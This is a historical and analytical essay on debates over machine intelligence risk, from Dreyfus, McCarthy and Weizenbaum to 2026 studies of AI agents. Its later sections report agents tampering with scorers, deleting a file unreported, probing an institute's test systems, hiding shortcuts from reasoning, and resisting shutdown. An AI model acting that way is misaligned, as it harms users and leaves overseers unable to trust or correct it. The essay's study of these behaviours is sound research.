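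Taube complained mainly about standards of evidence. If scientists accept an explanation merely because it could be true and nothing forbids it, he wrote, "science becomes indistinguishable from superstition". Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube’s Critique of AI*, quotes the passage and adds that Taube worried about governments wasting public money on speculative research. His standard suits decisions about government funding better than decisions about precautions. People insure their houses against fires that merely could happen, although insurers at least have records of earlier fires.

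Taube also thought that formal logic leaves out most of what words mean. He held that even "this stone is grey" draws part of its meaning from everything the stone is not, and that experience is a matter of feeling first and logic second. If he was right, a machine that handles only formal relations can't understand a sentence as a person does. But it might still act on the sentence effectively, which is all it would need to take control of anything.

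Dreyfus (1965) examined particular programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report RAND issued that December. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. He found early success followed by disappointment in game playing, problem solving and translation. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had written with Newell and Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and the work had mostly shown how complicated language is.

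Better programs might have fixed these failures, so Dreyfus asked what people do that the programs of the day did not. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts working through possible moves. He considers fewer than a hundred positions, so he can hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and every possible defender. Dreyfus thought that people take in such clues at the edge of their attention, without examining each one. He also thought that they can tell what matters in a problem, and that they make a word's meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

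Dreyfus then argued that no digital computer could work this way, because it can process only separate, unambiguous pieces of information.

| Area | Trouble with existing programs | Limit he claimed for every digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Games and betting | Chess programs either searched too many moves or threw out good ones. | Countless facts might decide a horse race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod. A machine that checks them all never finishes, and one that skips some will sometimes miss the fact that matters. |
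| Problem solving | Programmers sorted the important operations from the unimportant ones before the program started. | A program that did this sorting would need another program to tell it what was important, and so on without end. |
| Language | Programs could not choose between the meanings of a word. | Each word's meaning depends on the others, so a machine that must fix every meaning exactly has nowhere to start. |

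His best example came from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In it, a boy is looking for his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, since it would need to know the sizes of pens and boxes and endless other things.

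Dreyfus's claim about all computers is much weaker than his criticism of existing ones. He admitted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He dismissed the possibility for the practical reasons that nobody knew the brain's equations and that solving them would take far too long. His argument applies to programs built from explicit facts and rules, but a computer can also run a network that learns from examples, as Rosenblatt's Perceptron did. Digital computers now translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly with much larger networks of that general kind.

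In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT complained that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none would work. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus judged that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed, but conceded that this did not mean such AI was impossible.

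Even in 1965 he accepted that intelligent machines of an entirely different sort might be possible in the long run. In the meantime he wanted people and computers to work together. In chess, the player would pick out the interesting part of the board and the machine would count out the moves. This would keep a person in charge only as long as the machine remained bad at the person's part of the work.

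### McCarthy's letter

On 21 April 1972 McCarthy, by then at Stanford, wrote to Michie about the meeting Michie was planning at Lake Como. He used eleven numbered points to set out the position he would argue there, and he granted much of what Good had claimed.

McCarthy thought programs could probably be made more intelligent than people in every way. Nobody knew how long this would take, because researchers had most likely not identified the fundamental problems, and solving them might need a genius like Newton or Einstein. It might take five hundred years, "but it may be only five years". He thought a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer, so he did not expect people and robots to live as the equal partners of science fiction.

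He was less worried about motives. He wrote that robots were unlikely to develop human-like goals of freedom or power, because human motivation was so complex that someone would have to program it deliberately. He thought it was easier and better to write programs that would tell people how to achieve their goals within given constraints. With adequate safeguards, people would understand the consequences of acting on a computer's advice, and he expected AI to help them understand the effects of their policies much better than they did in 1972. He therefore thought people were unlikely to hand decisions to computers and get a startling result. But Wiener had already pointed out that a constraint helps only if someone has thought to state it.

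McCarthy thought the largest unknown was what people would want to do once they had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He wondered whether they would want to occupy the whole galaxy.

McCarthy thought a lot depended on how researchers achieved AI. They might come to understand intelligence and write programs accordingly, which was the approach he favoured and considered most likely to succeed. Or they might build a system that improved itself without anyone understanding the improvements. He admitted that this could be dangerous without precautions. For example, a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might do this more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". But he considered existing work of this kind "too primitive to be dangerous".

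The reward button undermines his earlier point about motives. The machine has no human longing for power, and nobody has programmed one into it, but controlling the designer is an effective way to get the button pressed. Someone could therefore accidentally build a machine that seeks control. Researchers now test trained AI systems for this possibility.

McCarthy concluded that policy could wait, because by the time people understood such machines well enough to build them, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies and could also ask the machine. He rejected the suggestion that scientists should do without AI's help, as mountaineers decline to reach a summit by helicopter, because humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any useful method. He thought anything researchers could build with existing knowledge would be much like other advances in productivity.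 He expected it to matter less than the home console and its accompanying information systems, which was a very good guess for 1972. He ended by doubting that the meeting was worthwhile, since the participants might "just waste each other's time".

His conclusion follows if people build the machine by understanding intelligence, because they would then have the knowledge by the time they had the machine. It doesn't follow for the self-improving system he had just described, because people could produce that system without understanding it. They could then trust its advice no more than they could trust the advice of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

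Not knowing the date is also a weaker reason for delay than it seems. Suppose safeguards take ten years to work out, and people can tell that a superhuman machine is coming only three years before it arrives. If they wait until then to start, the safeguards will be seven years late, whether the machine arrives in 1977 or in 2472. The delay is safe only if the warning is longer than the preparation. McCarthy had given a reason to expect a short warning when he wrote that one new generation of computer would take a machine from human intelligence to something much greater.

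He could fairly have answered that nobody can start a ten-year programme of safeguards for a machine whose design is completely unknown, because much of the work might not apply to the machine that is eventually built.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie had been trying to arrange the meeting since August 1970, when he first approached the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation owned the villa and eventually paid for the meeting.

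Michie's proposal drew on a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist and former colleague at Edinburgh, who thought the most important questions were ethical ones about responsibility. In April 1971 Michie planned to discuss threats, including unemployment, damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. Powell found in the archives that the working title then referred to the "social responsibility" of the machine intelligence worker, but that it had changed to "social implications" by the time the group met, from 11 to 15 June 1972.

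McCarthy came despite his doubts. The other academics were Michie, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London and Alan Robinson of Syracuse. Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had spent five years at ARPA. The banker was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference. But the villa's director counted her among the wives, and Green's outline of the discussion leaves her out, so it is now hard to tell what she contributed.

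According to Green's outline, the group worried about complex systems, city networks, megalomaniacs and international competition. Its members also worried that people would lose freedom as they transferred decisions to machines, and about a "democratic tyranny" that would use better methods to detect, persuade and coerce people. They could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers in "mixed societies".

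As remedies, they suggested that governments might monitor access to large databases and that computers might check proposals for new policies, an idea close to McCarthy's suggestion of asking the machine. Nobody proposed limiting the research itself. The outline listed about as many benefits as risks, including computer aids for artists and a richer mental life for ordinary citizens.

The group signed a muted statement at the end. They acknowledged "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, but held that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The statement committed nobody to further work.

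Michie was the exception. He asked for £4,000 to spend two years studying the subject with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed little support for the idea. He then tried to hold a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He had become frustrated with his colleagues by then, and invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and at some point proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh.

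### Funding and sincerity

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was too early "disingenuous". She thinks the researchers' own speculations about the future and threats to research funding helped motivate it.

Michie, at least, faced a real threat, because the British government had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the country's AI research. In his report, submitted in 1972 and published in 1973, Lighthill recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical uses, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie knew this was coming when he settled the final agenda. He had written in February that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell suggests that this is why a conference about threats came to cover benefits as well. That is plausible, though the evidence is mostly the timing.

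Funding explains much less of the advice to wait. A British report could not have led to cuts in McCarthy's budget at Stanford, and Powell herself attributes his position to optimism about AI. Balfour ran a bank and had no research grant to protect, yet he also doubted that the time was right. Michie had the most to lose from the Lighthill report, and he was the one who kept trying to continue the discussion.

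The group's conduct gives Powell a better argument. Its members speculated for five days after saying it was too early to do so. McCarthy was confident that AI would help people choose better policies, which was as much a guess as any of the predicted dangers. He seems to have applied a stricter standard to predictions of harm than to predictions of benefit. This inconsistency does not show that he was insincere, and he had given Michie the same reasons in a letter two months earlier.

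The argument for delay does not depend on its proponents' motives. In 1972 it was strong against detailed regulation, because the group had not considered neural networks and rules drafted at Lake Como might well have fitted the wrong technology. But it was weak against Michie's two-year study, which would have restricted nobody's research and cost very little. McCarthy's own letter contained a question worth studying, namely how to stop a machine from controlling the person who rewards it.

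### The poll of 67 computer scientists

Michie also surveyed his colleagues about what they expected. He gave the people at Lake Como the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He sent it to a larger group in 1972 and published results from 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence.

One survey question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reads the answers from Michie's graph as divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Hardly anyone expected it in less than 20 years, and the middle answer pointed to 2022. McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years was less useful for planning but probably better reflected what anyone knew.

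Another question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of respondents called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

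The survey has serious weaknesses. Michie did not explain how he chose the 67, and they all worked in or close to a field whose reputation was at stake. He did not report how many answered the question about takeover. If only 40 did, the half who chose "negligible" would be 20 people, less than a third of the sample. The options had no numbers attached, so two people who both put the risk at 5 percent could have chosen different ones. Michie acknowledged that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress or its social effects, and that he could only record samples of opinion.

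The results are still useful as evidence of disagreement. A large share of respondents thought the risk was substantial or worse, which is hard to guess from the statement signed at Lake Como. The answer "negligible" is harder to interpret, because it could have come from someone who agreed with Dreyfus and expected no such machine, or from someone who agreed with McCarthy and expected the machine but trusted the safeguards.

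## The fear that people would hand over decisions

Powell found that Michie's reading list for Lake Como also included an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Weizenbaum feared that people would stop using their own judgment because they had come to depend on programs nobody understood. The group at the villa listed a similar worry among future risks, but Weizenbaum thought it had already come true.

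### Programs without authors

Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, believed that governments and armies mostly relied on programs that were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" with no theory behind them. He granted that some programs rest on a theory that their users can look up. One was Mathlab, which solved problems in applied mathematics. A user who rejected one of its answers had to find either a programming error or a mistake in the mathematics. Dendral, which identified organic compounds, likewise rested on chemistry.

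He described how such a patchwork comes about. Teams of programmers work on it for years, adding whatever makes it run better, and most of them have left by the time anyone uses it. Suppose one of them makes the program ignore reports more than six hours old, because an unreliable teleprinter keeps repeating old messages. The teleprinter is later scrapped, but the rule stays, and the program now discards good reports. Other programmers have meanwhile written corrections that assume the rule is there, so removing it causes new errors.

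Weizenbaum concluded that people would make decisions by rules nobody could state, and that they would be unable to change those rules because any substantial change would probably stop the program from working. He quoted Wiener's 1960 warning about understanding machines too late, and wrote that this situation had arrived.

Weizenbaum worried most that nobody would have to answer for the results. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but the son could read the text, imagine its author and disagree with him. A patchwork program has no such author. Samuel and his colleagues had assumed that an engineer could trace a computer's error to the person responsible. In the programs Weizenbaum described, the engineer might find thirty people, each of whom had done something sensible at the time. According to Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics* (2022), the German physicist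 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker raised a similar concern in 1968, when he asked how people could remain free from "the control of anonymous powers".

Weizenbaum's main examples were military. He mentioned Pentagon war games and programs that selected targets in Vietnam, but gave no source for either. The Air Force did use computers in that war to process signals from sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and find trucks to bomb, so such systems existed. But he also needed to show that nobody understood them and that officers obeyed them anyway, and he described no case of an officer following a printout he would otherwise have doubted. He wrote that only censorship kept people from knowing how many errors with non-nuclear weapons had already occurred. Secrecy may explain why he had no evidence, but it doesn't support his claim.

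The only accident for which he gave a reference was civilian. On 11 September 1971, a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once, by his count. The accident shows how much damage a small mistake in a program can do, but it did not involve anyone giving up their judgment.

### Safeguard

There is much better evidence about Safeguard, a missile defence that the Nixon administration announced in March 1969. It replaced Sentinel, a plan to protect cities, and would mainly defend the bases of American Minuteman missiles. According to *SAFEGUARD SYSTEM*, the initial plan called for up to twelve sites. Safeguard kept Sentinel's computer, which *SAFEGUARD Data-Processing System* describes as able to use up to ten processors at once.

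The defence needed so much computing because it had only minutes to act. A long-range warhead travels at about seven kilometres a second. If, for illustration, a radar detects one 1,500 kilometres away, it will arrive in about three and a half minutes. Before then the defenders have to work out its path, distinguish it from decoys and pieces of the missile's fuel tank, choose an interceptor and launch it in time to meet the warhead. No crew could do this by hand for dozens of warheads. An officer might still decide whether to allow firing, but he would have to do so in advance or rely on what the computer showed him, whereas under SAGE he could at least have sent a pilot to look.

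Critics doubted that anyone could know whether the programs worked. According to The Harvard Crimson's *ABM Again*, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, argued that Safeguard would be the most complex system of its kind ever built and that nobody could test it in conditions like those of a nuclear attack. Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the State Department, made the same point to a Senate committee in April 1969.

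Programmers had particular reason to worry about this, because they can't test every case beforehand and find many of their mistakes only when people start using a program. A program whose behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no conditions has about a trillion possible combinations, and testing a thousand a second would take about 35 years. SAGE's programmers could watch their system handle real aircraft every day. Safeguard's engineers learned a lot from tests on Meck Island in the Pacific, including how fuel tanks break up, but they could not fire hundreds of warheads at the island while nuclear weapons exploded overhead. They also did not know which tricks a Soviet attacker would use to confuse the radar.

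The historian Rebecca Slayton found that computer professionals were among the many scientists who spoke out against the Safeguard antiballistic missile (ABM) system, according to *Who Speaks for Science?*, R&D World's report on her talk. Some of them organised as Computer Professionals Against ABM and questioned whether the system's computers would work when needed. In a chapter for a book edited by Chayes and Wiesner, Licklider, formerly of ARPA, argued that planners of large military programs usually underestimated the work and expected too much of the result. He said such programs became reliable through long use and repeated correction. Safeguard would have had no real use before the attack it was supposed to stop.

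Safeguard's defenders talked mostly about the Soviet threat. The strategist Donald Brennan argued that if the Soviet Union led in missile defence, it might come to think it could destroy the United States and survive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the system's opponents had to admit that the Minuteman bases would become vulnerable if the Soviet build-up continued. Their main objection was to Safeguard's few large, expensive radars, which an enemy could attack first. Software was an additional worry.

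Safeguard's defenders also had a reasonable answer on testing. A shield for missile bases can be useful without being reliable. If it stops half the warheads, some missiles will survive to retaliate, and a Soviet planner can't assume that the programs will fail. A shield for cities would have to be far better, since a single warhead could kill a million people. Nobody had tested bombers or missile submarines in a nuclear war either, and both countries depended on them. This last comparison slightly overstates the case for Safeguard, because a crew can fire a practice missile at an empty patch of ocean and see where it lands, whereas a defence has to cope with whatever the enemy does.

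Politicians were already relying on human experts whose arguments they could not check, and had to choose between them when they disagreed. Chayes asked how laymen could "make up our minds when the technical community is divided". According to *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists who advise the government, officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they had received on Safeguard. Sidney Drell, a physicist on one advisory committee, complained that a Pentagon research director had credited the committee with recommendations it never made. Albert Wohlstetter, who supported Safeguard, asked a professional society in November 1969 to investigate the conduct of its opponents.

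The builders finished one site, in North Dakota, and the government declared it fully operational in September 1975. *Safeguard Supplement* (1975) called it what was believed to be the most complex real-time system anyone had successfully undertaken. Its completion is good evidence against the view that the programs could never be written. But the government soon gave the site up, and nobody ever attacked it, so the programmers' doubt was never settled. R&D World reports that software errors in a later, smaller system, the Patriot, led to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

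### What computers ought not to do

Weizenbaum went further in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) reduces the book to a short argument. On this reading, Weizenbaum held that it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience can't be put into any language. He concluded that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture at the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the decisions Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers.

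Joseph Weizenbaum had a personal reason to think about psychotherapy. About ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated some of a therapist's conversation, and he was disturbed by how much people read into it.

Taube and Dreyfus based their cases on what computers would be unable to do, but Weizenbaum saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence, a statement from his book that he repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He thought this intelligence would always be alien in some human matters, because a computer would learn from different experiences than people do. He also feared that a mechanical therapist would push patients into seeing themselves as objects. A surgeon has to regard a patient's body as an object while he cuts, but Weizenbaum held that nobody should push patients into seeing themselves that way.

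Better engineering would therefore do less to answer the book's argument than the article's. If programmers could make patchwork programs understandable, Weizenbaum's 1972 complaint would be mostly resolved, but he would still have objected to a perfectly clear program that treated depression. The weakness of this objection is that he had no evidence of what such treatment would do to patients, and he admitted that people could disagree with his belief about it.

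### The replies

McCarthy wrote a hostile review. Judging from Weizenbaum's answer, McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. This is a strong reply, because someone who withholds a treatment that works owes the patient a reason. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. Both men were asking what should count as a cure. A trial could help settle that question if it measured more than symptoms.

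McCarthy also wondered who would enforce Weizenbaum's limits. Weizenbaum had written that people who know who they are do not need to ask what they should do. McCarthy found this menacing because applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum replied that he meant the opposite, that people need no experts to guide them on moral questions. But a hospital still has to decide whether to buy the program, and its doctors may consult their consciences and disagree. Buchanan remarked that people do not necessarily feel safer knowing that someone else has consulted his conscience.

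McCarthy weakened part of his case by attributing Weizenbaum's book to "new left" politics, which had no bearing on whether the book was right. Michie also called Weizenbaum's writing demagogy. He opposed the book mainly because he believed that reason and technology did more good than harm, but he took the problem of unintelligible programs seriously. Besides the audits he had already proposed, he wanted programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems.

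People who trusted computers could also point out that nobody fully understands the institutions that already run people's lives. A tax office applies rules written over decades by officials who have retired or died. No single person could explain all of them, yet millions of people pay what the office demands. If this lack of understanding were reason enough to reject a system, people would have to reject every modern government too. Computers have an advantage, because an investigator can rerun a program with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes, which he can't do with a ministry.

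This argument shows that incomprehensible systems are neither new nor always intolerable. It is a weaker answer to Weizenbaum's point about responsibility. A clerk who sees a bill for a million pounds addressed to a pensioner can stop it, and the pensioner can appeal to someone with the authority to cancel it. People can keep both safeguards when they bring in a computer, but they have to pay for them, and they often buy the computer to save money on clerks.

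Buchanan, who had worked on Dendral, replied that a program became less dangerous if it could show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. He asked how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. He also observed that if researchers gave up work with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, as Weizenbaum wanted, they would have to give up almost anything interesting, including work on energy and transport.

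Explanations are useful for a program like Dendral, in which people wrote the chemical rules. They help less if the program learned its own weights from examples, because the reasons it prints may not be the ones that produced the answer. Explanations also take time to read, and a Safeguard crew would have had almost none.

Buchanan also assumed that a competent manager would remain willing to overrule the program. If the program is right 95 times in 100, a manager who follows it and is wrong can blame the computer, but one who overrules it and is wrong must take the blame himself. He may therefore follow it even when he has good reason to doubt it, and an explanation won't change that unless his employer also changes how it treats people who speak up.

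The dispute returned in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought people should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that leaders at Meta and OpenAI publicly objected to this. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Weizenbaum's Vietnam example is hard to classify under Amodei's distinction, because choosing targets is a task that also determines whom a government kills.

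## Do machines keep to their makers' intentions?

Wiener and Samuel argued in 1960 about a program that played checkers. Learning machines now write software, manage files and send messages for paying customers. Several research groups have measured how often these machines do things their owners clearly did not want.

### What each man would predict

Samuel's view implies that a machine behaves badly only because of faulty equipment or mistaken instructions, whereas Wiener thought that a machine in perfect working order could raise its score in ways that went against its owner's wishes.

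The two predictions overlap, because Samuel could call any badly chosen score a mistake in the instructions. The most useful cases for comparing them are those in which the owner's wishes were clear and nothing had broken, but the machine pursued the score instead. Samuel's view would be more plausible if such cases were rare, or if they stopped once people worded their requests properly.

Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. It is hard to measure because researchers usually look for it by reading records of what a system did or asking another AI model to judge them, and both methods can be unreliable.

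### Training by reward

A language model, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, is a network with billions of adjustable weights. Engineers start with random weights and run a procedure that adjusts them until the network predicts the next word well across a huge amount of text. Then they train it by reward. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

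The score can come from people or from an automatic check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that engineers can train a second model on human preferences to do the scoring, but that in many reasoning tasks a program can check the outcome. For example, it can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether a piece of software passes its tests.

Samuel chose the features his checkers program could consider and fixed the value of having more pieces. Nobody makes these choices for a language model. Engineers write the training procedure, pick the tasks and build the graders, but training produces the weights, which contain no written rule such as "do not tamper with the tests".

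An example with invented numbers shows how cheating can grow under these conditions. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. It solves the task properly in 4 and passes by altering the tests in 6. The grader checks only whether the tests pass, so it gives all 10 passing attempts the same reward. Suppose that each round of training doubles how often the model uses each rewarded approach.

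| Attempts out of 100 | Proper solution | Altered tests | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 | 90 |
| After one round | 8 | 12 | 80 |
| After two rounds | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| After three rounds | 32 | 48 | 20 |

The pass rate has risen from 10 to 80 percent, but most of the passes now come from cheating. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and engineers try to catch such tricks. Still, nobody in the example told the model to cheat, and no part of the procedure malfunctioned.

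### How often AI agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 AI models working as agents, which carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. The testers counted it as cheating when an agent tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected.

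OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 percent. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0 and 18.6 percent. In one run that Faisal describes, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

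A defender of Samuel could say that the user should have mentioned the other team's files. This is the problem Wiener illustrated with the story of the monkey's paw, which grants wishes literally, whatever the wisher intended. A human assistant would probably have checked first without being told to.

Blaming the instructions is harder when they forbid what the machine did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, under rules about which methods are allowed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an automated monitor to search the test records for actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task. Every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. AISI does not use "cheating" to imply an intention to deceive, and it treats its counts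 as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. When testers later asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

In one of these tests, the staff had set up the task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI reports that it did no damage. Samuel could correctly point out that a person had made a mistake, but the mistake only made the task impossible and was not an instruction to attack the testing systems. An older program given an impossible task would have stopped or run forever.

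Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, the AI firm Hugging Face, while taking a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Ordinary users also complain about misbehaving agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports. Its automatic classifier rates about 79 percent of them as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how common misbehavior is.

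### A penalty that taught silence

Developers can try to correct cheating by lowering the score for it, but the penalty can go wrong in the same way as the rest of the score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such an accident at Google. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the reasoning the model writes while working towards an answer.

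Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts it took, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

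Mentions of cheating stayed about constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The engineers wanted less cheating, but their score also rewarded not talking about it. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model that does what its developers intend will behave the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the models apart, researchers have to make the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training.

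The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
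|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Late in training, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. In another example from the same work, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user.

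These versions of o3 had no safety training, so customers might not have seen the same behaviour. The researchers also chose the odd-number example because it was striking. But the experiment is close to a direct test of Wiener's claim. The copies started out the same and were given the same task, and the one that had learned that honesty scored badly usually broke its promise.

### Staying on without wanting to live

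Samuel denied that a machine has a will, and many people since have assumed that a machine without one can't be dangerous. Yet an aim such as staying switched on can follow from almost any task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the usual argument, which draws on a 2012 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

1. For a wide range of goals, a machine is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running.
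2. Machines with such goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. Since a machine that someone has shut down is no longer running, they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Suppose a program has to sort a firm's invoices and always picks the plan with the best chance of finishing. If it stays on, it has a 90 percent chance of finishing, but there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, if it leaves the switch alone and 90 percent if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. This result does not depend on a fear of death or on the task, and it would be the same for a program that proved theorems. McCarthy reached a similar result in 1972 with his machine that controls its designer to get a button pressed.

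Thorstad objects that a machine may have several goals at once, and some of them may count against resisting. If the program's score also loses 30 points for touching the switch, disabling the switch is worth only 60, so the program leaves it alone. The argument also has to cover machines whose actions would cause a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals a machine might have. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will not always do what people want, but he thinks that is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster.

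The objection shows that resistance is not inevitable. But a machine can still be dangerous without a will, because whether the program touches the switch depends entirely on what its score includes. The comparison with a dog is also optimistic, since people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them. Engineers can't write the 30-point penalty directly into a language model's weights, so they can only reward good behaviour in training and then test whether the model behaves as if the penalty were there.

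### Tests of shutdown, and whether they count

Thorstad summarises the most comprehensive test so far, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told each model partway through that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only with an instruction that shutdown overrode literally everything else.

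A Google DeepMind team examined an earlier version of this test in the 2025 paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the shutdown immediately in only 7 percent of 1,000 runs, although the team counted even saving its answers first as a failure. Warning the model in advance that it must comply raised this to 84 percent. It complied every time when the team stated clearly that shutdown mattered more than the problems and explained what complying involved, even when they added that they would wipe it and a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time if the order came after it had finished its work.

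The team concluded that the model was trying to finish its task under ambiguous instructions, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive. This is the best recent evidence for Samuel's view, because better instructions removed the bad behaviour completely. But the team wrote those instructions after watching the model fail. An owner who has not seen the failure has to foresee it, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance could return in a modified test.

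One reader replied that the team had described exactly what people worry about, a machine that resists shutdown because shutdown gets in the way of its task. One of the researchers answered that the particular task was enough to explain the behaviour, and that the results were not evidence that training had produced a general tendency to stay on, though they did not rule one out. I. J. Good's machine, which gains power by making itself indispensable, would need something like that general tendency. The tests have shown only resistance tied to a particular task, which does not require a will.

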